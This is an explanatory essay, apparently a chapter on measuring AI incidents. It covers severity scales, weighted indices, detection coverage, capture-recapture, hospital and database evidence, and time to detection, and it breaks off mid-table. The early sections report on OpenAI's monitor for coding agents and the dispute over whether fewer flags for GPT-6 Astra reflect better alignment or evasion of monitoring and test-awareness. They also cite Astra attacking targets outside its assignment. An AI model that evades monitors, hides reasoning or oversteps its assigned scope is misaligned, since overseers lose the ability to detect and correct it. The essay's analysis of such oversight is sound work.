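The GPT-5.5 system card used severity level 3 without defining it, as the blogger thezvi pointed out in *GPT 5.5*. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI defined levels 3 and 4 but said they were not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. The severity-3 rate was 0.01% for GPT-5.5 and 0.135% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but because the scale changed, the ratio of those rates can't show how much worse Sol was.

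At the time of GPT-5.5, OpenAI also tested how well its monitor recognised severity 3. The monitor assigned severity 3 or higher 97.6% of the time on 21 real transcripts that staff had labelled severity 3, and 69% of the time on 63 that staff considered borderline.

The monitor was much worse at grading unfamiliar faults. When researchers removed the description of a fault's category from its instructions, it still rated 95% of the severity-3 cases at 2 or higher, but fewer than half at 3. At the time, human reviewers mainly read cases at levels 3 and 4. A new kind of serious fault could therefore be graded 2, along with thousands of trivial ones, although OpenAI said it was building extra stages to pick out unusual cases at the lower levels.

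### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

The GPT-6 Astra system card has the most detailed severity comparison of two models. In the simulation of 54,218 coding tasks by OpenAI employees, the monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%) as severity 3, so Astra's rate was 53% lower.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. If the flags are independent, a 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%. Lower-severity flags fell too, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, although Astra received more flags for searching for credentials.

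Neither model received a severity-4 flag. By the rule of three, zero cases in 54,218 tasks are compatible with a true rate of up to about 55 per million. At that rate, a test of this size would find no cases about one time in 20, and an operator running a million such tasks a day would have about 55 cases daily. If the monitor recognised only half of severity-4 cases, the upper limit would be about 111 per million. How well it recognises real cases is unknown, because OpenAI has seen only false alarms and artificial tests of the monitor trigger this level.

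### The dispute over the comparison

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, called Astra "better aligned" than Sol. As part of the evidence, it said Astra had received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour, but it did not give the counts.

Critics objected that a fall in flags could mean that the monitor was catching less. The monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and the system card reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, had already written in its June review of Sol that it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. METR thought that settling the question would require deep access to a company's internal systems.

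If the monitor caught 98% of Sol's severity-3 cases, it would have to catch only about 45% of Astra's to explain the whole difference between the two models, ignoring false alarms. OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which researchers told it to try, so a drop that large in ordinary coding work is possible but unproven.

Another objection was that Astra may have behaved well because it recognised a test. Its reasoning showed signs of this in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol. However, a model could recognise a test without writing it down, and this method would not exclude those tasks.

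Critics also argued that training may have removed particular faults without changing the tendencies behind them. The same card describes simulated cybersecurity exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 attempts when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Employees' coding tasks contain few situations like these, so a low flag rate on those tasks is little evidence of how Astra behaves in such situations.

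On 9 September OpenAI revised the card's alignment section without changing the flag counts. It clarified which tests it had built after training and how they related to training, and added that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. It also asked readers to consider the results alongside the remaining failures, the signs that Astra recognised tests and the limits of monitoring.

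The counts are good evidence that the monitor found less serious misbehaviour from Astra on these tasks, but weak evidence that Astra is better aligned in general. The zero count at severity 4 doesn't favour either model.

### Why level numbers can't be averaged

Severity levels rank incidents, but the difference in severity between neighbouring levels can vary. Averaging the level numbers treats these differences as equal.

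Suppose an operator has two incidents at level 2 on the MIT FutureTech financial scale in one quarter, each costing $500,000. In the next quarter, it has one at level 1, costing $5,000, and one at level 3, costing $50 million. The average level is 2 in both quarters, but total losses are about 50 times as large in the second.

The average can also improve as harm grows. A quarter with a single level 3 incident has an average of 3. If nine level 1 incidents happen as well, the average drops to 1.2, even though more people were hurt. An operator can avoid both problems by reporting the number of incidents at each level, or the number at or above each level.

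### Weighted indices

Some organisations want a single number anyway, and give each level a weight:

index = w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + w₃n₃ + …

Here n is the number of incidents at a level and w is its weight. The weights are exchange rates. With weights of 1, 10 and 100, the operator is stating that 100 minor incidents are exactly as bad as one serious one. Suppose Fernhill has these two quarters:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Index with weights 1, 3, 10 | Index with weights 1, 10, 100 | Index with weights 1, 30, 1,000 |
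|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 300 | 20 | 1 | 370 | 600 | 1,900 |
| Second quarter | 100 | 10 | 3 | 160 | 500 | 3,400 |

Depending on the severity weights, Fernhill's safety improved by 57%, improved by 17%, or worsened by 79%. The right weights can't be calculated, because choosing them is a moral judgement about how many small harms equal a large one. Fernhill should therefore set the weights in advance and publish the counts beside the index.

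The weights matter less when flags change in the same direction at every level. Astra had 30% fewer flags than Sol at levels 1 and 2 combined and 53% fewer at level 3. If levels 1 and 2 share a weight, any index with positive weights would be between 30% and 53% lower for Astra.

### When a few cases hold most of the harm

Measuring harm directly, such as by counting the people hurt, avoids unequal steps between severity levels. But the average may still be useless if harm is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few incidents account for most of it.

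Suppose 99 of every 100 incidents at Fernhill harm one person each and the other harms 10,000. The true average is about 101 people harmed per incident. With 20 incidents a quarter, about 82% of quarters would contain no large incident and have an average of 1. The remaining quarters would have an average of about 501 or more. No quarter's average would be close to the true average, and a run of quarters without a large incident would wrongly suggest that incidents are small.

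Statisticians often model such harms with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an incident's harm exceeds x is proportional to x^(−α). A smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 1.1, the worst 1% of incidents cause about two thirds of all harm. If α is 2 or less, the variance is infinite and the usual standard errors are invalid. If α is 1 or less, the mean is also infinite, so the sample average doesn't converge as the operator records more incidents.

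Harm from chatbots may well follow this pattern, since one faulty update can reach every user at once, but this is uncertain because operators rarely publish the harm done by each incident. Fernhill could publish its total harm with and without the largest incident, which would at least show how much of the total came from that incident.

### Do minor incidents predict major ones?

If the rate of minor incidents predicted the rate of severe ones, an operator could estimate its risk of a disaster from its many small faults. The idea comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company and claimed in 1931 that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Safety managers draw this ratio as a triangle, and many concluded that reducing the accidents at the bottom would reduce those at the top in proportion.

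Later researchers could not check Heinrich's ratio because the records behind it were no longer available. Better evidence supports a looser version of the claim. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, studied more than 25,000 workplaces and found that those with more low-severity incidents were more likely to have a death over time. Whether the data formed a triangle depended on how the researchers divided incidents by severity. The study supports using minor incidents as a warning sign for a workplace, but it doesn't establish a fixed ratio or show that preventing any minor incident makes a death less likely.

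OpenAI's figures allow a small test of this idea for AI agents. Sol had about 145 tasks with a level 1 or 2 flag for every severity-3 flag, and Astra had about 217. Minor flags fell 30% from Sol to Astra, so a constant ratio would have given Astra about 51 severity-3 flags instead of 34. That gap is about as large as chance could plausibly produce. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, low-severity misbehaviour rose slightly while the severity-3 rate stayed at 0.01%. In each comparison, one monitor graded all the levels, so a change in what it detected could also have shifted the rates at every level together.

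Minor incidents are most informative when they share a cause with serious ones. A model that praises a user's plan to buy an expensive boat may have the same fault as one that praises a decision to stop taking epilepsy tablets. Needless refusals probably have a different cause, and an update that halved them could make dangerous advice more common. If most of Fernhill's minor incidents were refusals, such an update would shrink the bottom of its triangle even if the risk of serious incidents rose. Fernhill should therefore track minor incidents separately by cause.

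### A severity table for Fernhill

Fernhill could use one set of levels to grade actual harm and potential harm separately:

| Level | Health | Money and data, after refunds and restored backups |
|---|---|---|
| 0. None | No effect | No loss |
| 1. Minor | Brief distress or discomfort | Loss under $1,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Needs treatment, but no hospital stay | Loss of $1,000 to $50,000, or private data seen by a few outsiders |
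| 3. Serious | Hospital stay or lasting injury | Loss over $50,000, or sensitive data made public |
| 4. Critical | Death | Loss of a home or livelihood, or exposed data that put someone's life in danger |

The harm to the worst-affected person determines the level, and if the two columns give different levels, the higher one applies. Fernhill records the number of people harmed separately, so that 1,000 brief upsets are never rated as severe as a death. For potential harm, reviewers grade the worst outcome that a competent professional would have warned the user about. They raise that grade by one level, up to a maximum of 4, if the conversation showed that the user was a child or in crisis.

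If Fernhill can't find out what happened to the users, it records actual harm as unknown instead of 0. Two reviewers independently grade any incident that might be level 3 or above, and Fernhill keeps both grades to measure how often they agree. Fernhill also sends any incident with actual harm at level 3 or 4 to the legal team, because a hospital stay can make it a serious incident under EU rules.

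Here is how five incidents might look in the log:

| Incident | Actual harm | Potential harm | People known to be harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several hundred replies praising risky decisions, including the epilepsy reply | Unknown | 4 | 0 |
| Faulty update with 500,000 bad replies | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Painkiller dose given to a man with undisclosed kidney disease | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Return of the faulty update's fault, with nobody hurt | 0 | 4 | 0 |
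| Wrong opening hours for a museum | 1 | 1 | 40 |

By actual harm, Fernhill has two incidents at level 3, one at level 1, one at level 0 and one unknown. By potential harm, it has four at level 4 and one at level 1.

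## Incidents that are never detected

Fernhill's severity table includes only the incidents that somebody at the company learned of. Detection coverage is the share of all incidents that the operator ever learns of, whether from its own monitoring, a complaint or a newspaper. If every recorded incident is real, then:

recorded incidents = incidents that occurred × coverage

Suppose 100 incidents occur at Fernhill in a year and it learns of 40. The table shows two ways the next year could go.

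| | Incidents that occurred | Coverage | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Next year, with better monitoring | 80 | 75% | 60 |
| Next year, with worse monitoring | 120 | 25% | 30 |

The recorded number of incidents rises by half with better monitoring, even though the actual number fell by a fifth, and drops by a quarter with worse monitoring, even though the actual number rose by a fifth.

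The chance of detecting an incident depends heavily on how many bad replies it includes. Suppose Fernhill grades a random 1% of its replies and the grader catches 90% of the violations in that sample. Each bad reply then has a 0.9% chance of being flagged. An incident with a single bad reply will almost certainly go unflagged, one with 100 has about a 60% chance of producing at least one flag, and one with 1,000 is almost certain to produce one, though somebody still has to act on it.

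Coverage of a quarter also rises over time, as complaints and lawsuits arrive. To compare quarters fairly, Fernhill should count each quarter's incidents after the same delay, perhaps six months after the quarter ends. An incident that nobody ever finds has no detection time, so it is also missing from the average time to detection.

### Planting known faults

An operator can test its monitoring by planting faults. Fernhill could write 50 sets of bad replies, each imitating a different incident, and insert them into the traffic that its graders and reviewers check, without showing them to users. If staff open incidents for 30 of the 50, the estimated coverage is 60%, with a 95% interval from 45% to 74%.

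This works only if staff can't recognise the planted faults and the faults are as hard to find as real ones. The second condition is hard to meet because people can plant only faults they have thought of. For instance, OpenAI's monitor for coding agents was much worse at grading faults that its instructions didn't describe, so a test using only the faults they described would have overstated its performance. Users never see the planted faults, so the test also can't measure how many incidents Fernhill would learn of from complaints.

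### Reviewing old traffic again

Fernhill could instead ask reviewers to read a random sample of old conversations without looking at the incident log. They would list the incidents they found and then check how many were in the log.

At 20 violations per million replies, reviewers would have to read about 5 million replies to find 100 violations. Fernhill would probably use a grader to narrow the search, but if it used the same grader as its everyday monitoring, the review would miss the incidents that monitoring missed and overestimate coverage. Reviewers also can't identify harm unless the record contains evidence of it. A reviewer who reads the epilepsy conversation can see the bad advice but not the seizure three months later.

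Large incidents are also more likely to appear in a random sample of replies. Suppose Fernhill knows about one incident with 9,000 bad replies and has missed 99 incidents with 10 each. About 90% of the bad replies in a random sample would come from the known incident, although Fernhill has detected only 1% of the incidents. To estimate coverage, reviewers have to group the replies into incidents and give less weight to the large ones.

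### Comparing with outside reports

Journalists, researchers, regulators and users' families find some incidents on their own. Suppose outsiders report 40 incidents at Fernhill in a year, and its monitoring had already found 12 of them. Fernhill can then estimate that its monitoring detects 12 ÷ 40, or 30%, of incidents.

This assumes that the outside reports are true and that the 40 incidents are typical of the rest. Outsiders tend to report incidents that are dramatic or easy to show in a screenshot, and Fernhill's monitoring may be better or worse at finding those than quieter ones. Fernhill also needs to record how it first learned of each incident. Otherwise, if it adds the other 28 to its log and does the comparison a month later, all 40 will match and coverage will appear to be 100%.

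### Capture–recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and later making a second catch. If 30% of the second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about 30% of the fish. Capture–recapture applies the same reasoning to incidents, with two sources in place of two catches:

estimated total = (found by monitoring × reported by outsiders) ÷ found in both

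If Fernhill's monitoring found 60 incidents in the year, outsiders reported 40, and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200 incidents.

| | Outsiders reported | Outsiders did not report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring found | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Monitoring did not find | 28 | 112 (estimated) | 140 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Fernhill's monitoring detected 60 of an estimated 200 incidents, or 30%, the same coverage as in the comparison with outside reports. Capture–recapture also estimates the total number of incidents, and therefore how many nobody found, which here is 112. With the outside reports included, Fernhill knows of 88 incidents, or 44% of the estimated total.

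The estimate is imprecise because it depends on only 12 matches. The exact 95% interval for 12 out of 40 runs from 17% to 47%, which gives a total of about 130 to 360 incidents.

Both lists must cover the same period and use the same definition of an incident, and staff must correctly identify which incidents appear on both. A newspaper story about "a man who lost his savings" may be hard to connect to an entry in Fernhill's log. If staff missed 4 of the 12 matches, the estimate would rise from 200 to 300.

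### When the two sources are linked

The formula also assumes that the sources are independent, meaning that outsiders are equally likely to report an incident whether or not monitoring found it. The table shows three situations that would all give Fernhill the same counts of 60, 40 and 12.

| Situation | Group of incidents | Occurred | Monitoring found | Outsiders reported | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
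| Independent sources | All | 200 | 60 | 40 | 12 |
| Both sources favour conspicuous incidents | Conspicuous | 80 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| | Other | 200 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Each source favours a different kind | Violent or sexual content | 60 | 48 | 10 | 8 |
| | Bad advice and flattery | 90 | 12 | 30 | 4 |

If both sources are more likely to include conspicuous incidents, they overlap more than they would by chance, and the formula gives too low a total. In this example, the true number is then 280, so coverage is 21% rather than the formula's 30%. If each source is more likely to include a different kind of incident, they overlap less and the formula gives too high a total. The true number is then 150 and coverage is 40%.

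Nobody can tell from the three counts which situation applies, but Fernhill can show how much the answer depends on it. Let θ be the odds that outsiders report an incident that monitoring found, divided by the odds that they report one it missed. Independence means θ = 1. In general:

total = 88 + 112 × θ

If θ is 2, the total is 312 and coverage is 19%. If θ is 0.5, the total is 144 and coverage is 42%. Fernhill could publish this range beside its estimate.

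Reports in one source can also come from the other. Suppose 6 of the 12 matches are news stories that repeat Fernhill's announcements. Excluding them leaves 34 incidents that outsiders reported independently, 6 of which monitoring had also found, and raises the estimate to 60 × 34 ÷ 6 = 340.

A third source, such as insurance claims, would let Fernhill estimate the links between pairs of sources. But adding sources doesn't help count incidents that none of them could find. If a user follows bad advice, is harmed, never connects the harm to the chatbot and deletes the conversation, the incident cannot appear on any list.

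### Patient harm in American hospitals

Hospitals have had incident reporting systems for much longer than AI companies. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has twice measured what share of incidents those hospital systems capture by re-reviewing a random sample.

HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) covers 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008 and were insured by Medicare, the public programme mainly for older people. Nurses and medical coders screened their records for signs of harm, and physicians then reviewed the 420 suspicious cases and identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. Investigators asked the hospitals whether their reporting systems contained each event, and received answers about 293.

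The hospitals' reporting systems contained 40 of the 293 events, or about 14%. All 189 hospitals that responded had such a system, so having one does not ensure that most events are reported. Severity made little difference, as staff had reported only 2 of the 18 events that led to death or permanent disability.

The hospitals' administrators attributed most of the gap to staff not recognising events as reportable harm, as happened with 62% of all events. Staff tended to associate incident reports with mistakes, so they often didn't report harm that was a known side effect or that involved no obvious error. Another 25% of all events were of a kind that staff usually reported but hadn't in that case. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 catheter-related events. Some administrators worried that such gaps steer safety work towards sudden, visible events such as falls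 and away from slower ones such as blood clots.

The true coverage may have been somewhat higher than 14%. The investigators asked about events two years after they happened, and hospitals may have lost some records or withheld them for fear of lawsuits. But the physicians could have missed some harm in the patients' files, and there is no measure of how much.

The second study, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, found 299 harm events in the records of 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals missed 49% of the 266 events they answered questions about, and investigators could not determine whether they had captured another 16%. Hospitals therefore captured between 35% and 51% of those 266 events. HHS OIG recommended that federal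 agencies agree on common definitions of harm, because hospitals had often missed events by defining harm narrowly.

HHS OIG regards the rise from 14% as a sign of improvement, and it probably is, but part of the rise may come from a wider definition. The second study counted events found by "other surveillance systems" as well as by incident reports. Medical record reviews flagged about half of the events that hospitals captured in 2018, whereas nurses reported 31 of the 40 captured in 2008.

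The two studies also give a real example of coverage changing a count. Physicians found about 39 harm events per 100 patients in both samples. The hospitals' systems recorded about 5 per 100 patients in 2008 and at least 14 in 2018. Anyone relying on the hospitals' records alone would have concluded that harm had more than doubled.

Reports to authorities covered even less. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that 15 of the 94 events hospitals captured met the criteria for mandatory reporting, and that hospitals had reported 5. (CMS is the federal agency that runs Medicare.) Two of the unreported events contributed to patients' deaths. Staff were often unsure whether an event met the criteria, and an AI operator could easily have the same difficulty applying the EU's definition of a serious incident.

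Clearer definitions would not get every incident reported. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*, a list of its work on patient harm, includes a September 2025 finding that nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls with major injury and hospitalisation, even though such falls are clearly incidents.

The hospital figures can't be applied directly to chatbots. Hospitals keep a detailed record of each patient, and nurses see patients for days, whereas Fernhill usually knows only what the user typed. This suggests that Fernhill detects a smaller share of harm to users than hospitals detect of harm to patients. Fernhill does have an advantage in detecting bad replies, because software can check every conversation Fernhill is allowed to read.

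### Obstacles to monitoring AI

In 2025, Rao and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology collected experts' accounts of what makes deployed AI hard to monitor. They held three workshops, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers.

Several obstacles would reduce the share of incidents that are detected. Logs may be spread across many computers, so no single team sees enough evidence of an incident to raise an alarm. Gradual drift in a model's behaviour is hard to notice, and a model that behaves deceptively may hide its own faults. Organisations share little information about incidents, so an operator may not know to look for a fault that a competitor has already found. Many organisations also struggle to hire enough people with the right skills.

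The experts had not settled how often operators should monitor their systems, how much of the monitoring to automate, or how to avoid placing too much of the burden on users.

This evidence is qualitative. It helps explain why operators miss incidents, but an operator can't use it to estimate how many it has missed.

### Public incident databases

Outsiders who want to know whether AI is causing more harm often turn to public databases. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, lists 233 incidents from the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. Booth (2026) cited the database's rising totals in a TIME article on how AI's potential to cause harm had become clearer.

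The number of reports is the product of three things:

reports = amount of use × incidents per unit of use × share of incidents reported

Very different combinations could produce a 55% rise. Each number in the table is the 2025 value divided by the 2024 value.

| Explanation | Use | Incidents per unit of use | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI became more harmful | 1 | 1.55 | 1 | 1.55 |
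| People used it more | 1.55 | 1 | 1 | 1.55 |
| People reported more | 1 | 1 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| AI became safer, but people used it far more and reported slightly more | 2 | 0.7 | 1.11 | 1.55 |

Total harm grew in three of the four rows, but AI became more dangerous to use only in the first. The database supplies the last column, and readers need other data for the other columns.

Stanford HAI notes that the database's coverage also favours English-language media and highly visible incidents, and that manual review makes its records more reliable but slows additions. Totals for past years change as editors add older cases. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counted 108 incidents added to the database between November 2025 and January 2026. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which automatically collects news stories in several languages, recorded 435 incidents in January 2026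 alone.

Stanford HAI points out that both databases show a sharp increase. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both depend heavily on news coverage. If journalists become more interested in AI, both totals will rise even if the number of incidents stays the same.

The results of a business survey in the same Stanford report are less dramatic. The share of organisations that reported any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. The survey doesn't depend on press coverage, but organisations can report only the incidents they know about.

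### Self-driving cars and deepfakes

California's official records offer a rare way to check a press-based incident database. Companies that test self-driving cars on the state's public roads must report every collision within ten days and how many miles their cars drove each year, or face penalties. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compares these collision reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025.

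The database had at most 4 incidents a month, while the official records had up to 22 collisions. The two monthly series barely moved together, with a correlation of 0.12. Allowing for a two-month delay in press coverage raised the correlation only to 0.20, which was not statistically significant. The researchers also used each source separately to assign every month to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two assignments matched 15% of the time, compared with about 10% expected by chance (a kappa of 0.06).

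The database and the official records disagreed most sharply after October 2023, when the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations because one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. Over the following months, incidents in the database rose as coverage surged, while Cruise's collisions in the official records fell from six to eight a month to almost none because its cars had stopped driving.

Some of the mismatch arises because the two sources count different things. The database includes near misses, software faults and incidents outside California, while the official records include collisions too minor for newspapers to cover. The comparison still shows that, for self-driving cars, monthly changes in press reports are a poor guide to monthly changes in collisions, but because of these differences it does not measure the database's coverage.

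With the mileage data, the researchers could separate the amount of driving from the risk per mile. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat while the rate per million miles appeared to fall. They attribute the incidents observed to growth in driving rather than worsening safety. The fall in the rate could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), so their conclusion is plausible but far from firm.

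Most kinds of AI harm have no measure of use equivalent to miles driven. For deepfakes, researchers estimated use from the popularity of eight open-source tools on GitHub, and public attention from Google searches. Incidents in the database surged in 2023, but after adjustment for use and attention, the main rise came in March 2022. The size of the adjustment is uncertain. A typical increase in search interest was associated with 88% more recorded incidents, but the association was not statistically significant, and a tool's popularity on GitHub is only a rough guide to how many deepfakes people make with it.

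News coverage can drop such caveats. Atherton's roundup, an informal blog post on the database's website, described deepfake-enabled fraud as "now a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported in a headline that such fraud was happening "on an industrial scale" and attributed the finding to a "study".

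## Time to detection

An operator can measure the time to detection for the incidents it does learn of. Gaikwad's draft defines the start and end of this interval by naming the events that make up an incident. The table shows those events on an invented timeline for the fault behind Fernhill's epilepsy reply.

| Event | Meaning | At Fernhill |
|---|---|---|
| Departure | Behaviour first departs from what the operator intends | Monday 2 March, 10:00: an update goes out |
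| Detection | A monitoring system produces a signal that staff later connect to the incident | Saturday 7 March, 03:00: the grader flags the epilepsy reply |
| Notification | The information reaches a responsible person | Monday 9 March, 09:00: a reviewer reads the flag |
| Routing | The team that will carry out the response receives the case | Monday 9 March, 15:00 |
| Confirmation | Staff decide that it is an incident and assign it to a class | Tuesday 10 March, 11:00 |
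| Mitigation | A change reduces the harm to users without removing the cause | Tuesday 10 March, 16:00: staff add an instruction not to praise medical decisions |
| Recovery | Behaviour is again what the operator intends | Wednesday 11 March, 12:00: all users are back on the previous model |
| Reversion | The operator has removed every temporary fix | Thursday 2 April: a corrected update replaces the old model |

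Diagnosis, the point at which the operator establishes the cause, has no fixed place in the order. Fernhill's engineers found the cause on 20 March, between recovery and reversion, but they could have found it before the mitigation or not at all. Some other events can also occur in a different order. An automatic filter might reduce the harm before any person knows about the fault, and a case can reach the right team before anyone confirms that it is an incident.

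Time to detection is the interval from departure to detection, which was 4 days and 17 hours here. The flag then went unread over the weekend, and the interval from detection to notification was another 2 days and 6 hours. Gaikwad notes that operators use the abbreviation MTTD for either interval. Fernhill could therefore report an MTTD of almost five days or about two, although nearly seven days passed before a person looked at the problem.

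Faster detection doesn't shorten the later steps. If the grader had flagged the reply two days earlier and staff had taken just as long over the rest, users would have had the old behaviour back two days sooner, but the time from notification to recovery would still have been 2 days and 3 hours. The draft therefore requires operators to report each interval separately, even if they also publish a total.

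### Signals found afterwards

Staff usually work out the time of detection afterwards by looking for the earliest signal connected to the incident. Suppose Fernhill's engineers later discover that the grader had also flagged a similar reply on 4 March, but a reviewer had dismissed it as a false alarm. Detection moves back to 4 March, so the time to detection drops by about three days and the monitoring appears faster, even though the company ignored the earlier flag. Under the draft, a report must state whether the operator recorded the detection at the time or established it afterwards.

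An incident that the operator first hears about from a user has no detection date. If the woman's brother had complained on 6 March, before the grader flagged anything, Fernhill would have had a notification date but no detection date. Entering 6 March for both would wrongly count the incident as one that monitoring found. Fernhill can still measure the time from departure to notification for such incidents, and should report it separately.

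### When the start is unknown

Fernhill could date the start of the epilepsy fault because it knew when the update went out. Many faults have no dated event like this to mark their start, and the evidence may no longer exist by the time anyone looks for it.

Suppose Fernhill deletes conversations after 30 days. On 1 October, staff discover that the model has been giving wrong advice about tenants' rights. The oldest remaining conversations, from 1 September, already contain the error. The fault might have begun on 31 August or two years earlier, so Fernhill knows only that the time to detection was at least 30 days.

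Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), an annual review by Google's security consultancy, describes a family of intrusions that went unnoticed for 393 days on average. Companies typically keep logs for 90 days, so by the time they discovered one of these intrusions, the records of how it began were usually gone.

Under Gaikwad's draft, an operator that can't establish when the departure started must report the interval from departure to detection as "undetermined". It may not enter zero or leave the interval out, because a reader couldn't then tell a missing value from an instant detection.

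The choice can change an average considerably. Suppose Fernhill has ten incidents in a quarter. It detects eight after two days each. The other two began before its oldest logs, so they had been running for at least 30 days when it detected them.

| Treatment of the two unknown starts | Mean time to detection |
|---|---|
| Enter zero | 1.6 days |
| Leave them out | 2 days |
| Enter the 30-day minimum | At least 7.6 days |

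Only the last row is consistent with what Fernhill knows, and it is a lower limit. The true mean could be several months.

An operator can sometimes recover a start date in other ways. Records of updates usually outlast conversations, so Fernhill could replay the tenants' questions through saved copies of earlier models and see which version first gave the wrong advice. It could also keep daily counts of what its graders flagged, which can be stored for longer because they contain no user's words. The draft allows such reconstructions if the report explains the evidence and the method. Neither approach would date every fault. Old counts cover only the behaviours that had a grader at the time, and replaying questions won't reveal a fault in the servers.

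Some faults also have no clear starting moment. If a model becomes slightly more flattering with each of six updates, Fernhill has to choose how much flattery counts as a fault, and its time to detection depends on that choice.

### Detection speed and graded volume

Because a rise in a rate shows up only over many replies, the delay before detection depends on how many replies the operator grades.

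Suppose again that Fernhill's violation rate doubles overnight from 20 to 40 per million outputs, and that its grader makes no mistakes. If Fernhill grades 100,000 outputs a day, it goes from finding 2 violations a day to 4, which could easily be chance. If it grades 10 million, it goes from 200 to 400, which is too large an increase to be chance.

To calculate the detection delay, Fernhill needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. In the table, it raises one when the daily count reaches a level that chance alone would reach about once in 1,000 days at the normal rate.

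| Outputs graded a day | Normal daily count | Count after doubling | Alarm at | Chance of an alarm each day after doubling | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 5% | 20 days |
| 1 million | 20 | 40 | 36 | 76% | 1.3 days |
| 10 million | 200 | 400 | 245 | Almost 100% | 1 day |

At the lowest grading volume, users would receive about 13,000 extra bad replies during the average wait for detection. Grading ten times as many outputs would prevent most of them, but increasing the number graded from 1 million to 10 million would shorten the wait by only a few hours.

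A better alarm rule can partly make up for low volume. If Fernhill grades 100,000 outputs a day and counts violations by week, it normally finds 14 a week, or 28 after the rate doubles. An alarm at 25 would go off by chance about once in four years and would catch the doubling after nine or ten days on average. The weekly rule is slower to catch large increases, since a tenfold rise would almost certainly set off the daily alarm on the first day. Fernhill could run both rules, with slightly more false alarms.

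Grading errors delay detection. Fernhill's grader flags 118 outputs per million, and 100 of those flags are false alarms. When the true rate doubles, the flags rise only from 118 to 136. At 1 million graded outputs a day, an alarm based on raw flags would take about 12 days on average to catch a change that it would catch in 1.3 days with a perfect grader. Fernhill could avoid most of this delay by having reviewers check each day's 118 flags, which would take about four hours.

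Small operators can't grade more outputs than they produce, however much they spend. A company whose chatbot writes 100,000 replies a day can grade every one and still take weeks to notice a doubling. Its time to detection will be longer than Fernhill's even if its monitoring is just as good, which is one reason Gaikwad warns against comparing intervals between operators. It is more informative to measure the delay in graded outputs than in days. In the table, the 20-day and 1.3-day waits correspond to about 2 million and 1.3 million outputs.

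### Which incidents enter the average

The average leaves out undetected incidents. As Gaikwad points out, reported intervals therefore get shorter when an operator finds a smaller share of its incidents, even if the service and the response stay the same.

Suppose 20 incidents begin at Fernhill in a year. Ten are obvious, and staff find each after one day. The other ten are subtle, and a monthly review of old conversations finds them after 60 days on average. The mean is 30.5 days. If Fernhill then cancels the review, subtle incidents no longer enter its records and the mean falls to one day. A manager who saw only the mean would think detection had become 30 times as fast.

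Better monitoring can raise the mean time to detection. Suppose Fernhill detects ten incidents in a quarter, on average two days after they began. In the same quarter, it introduces a new grader, which uncovers two faults that began 90 and 120 days earlier. The mean rises from two days to (10 × 2 + 90 + 120) ÷ 12, or about 19 days, even though both faults would still be running without the new grader.

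Fernhill assigns each incident to the quarter in which the bad behaviour began, so the two old faults raise the averages of earlier quarters and the current quarter's average stays at two days. This rule makes recent quarters look better than they are, because incidents that take longer to detect are missing at first. For example, a first-quarter figure compiled on 31 March can include an incident that began on 20 March only if Fernhill found it within 11 days. Fernhill should therefore wait as long to publish these averages as it does to publish its incident counts, and print its estimate of detection coverage beside each average.

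Faults that Fernhill plants to test its monitoring avoid both problems, because staff know when each one began and which ones nobody found. Suppose staff find 30 of the 50 planted faults within a month, including the 25th on day nine. They have then found half of all the planted faults within nine days. An average over the 30 they found would exclude the 20 that were hardest to find. As with coverage, the result applies to real incidents only if the planted faults are as hard to find as real ones.

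### Anthropic's three bugs

Anthropic's account of the faults that made Claude's replies worse in August and September 2025 contains enough dates to try these definitions on a real case. The three bugs overlapped:

| Bug | Began | First fix or rollback | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong type of server | 5 August | 4 September | 30 |
| Stray characters and errors appeared in replies | 25 August | 2 September | 8 |
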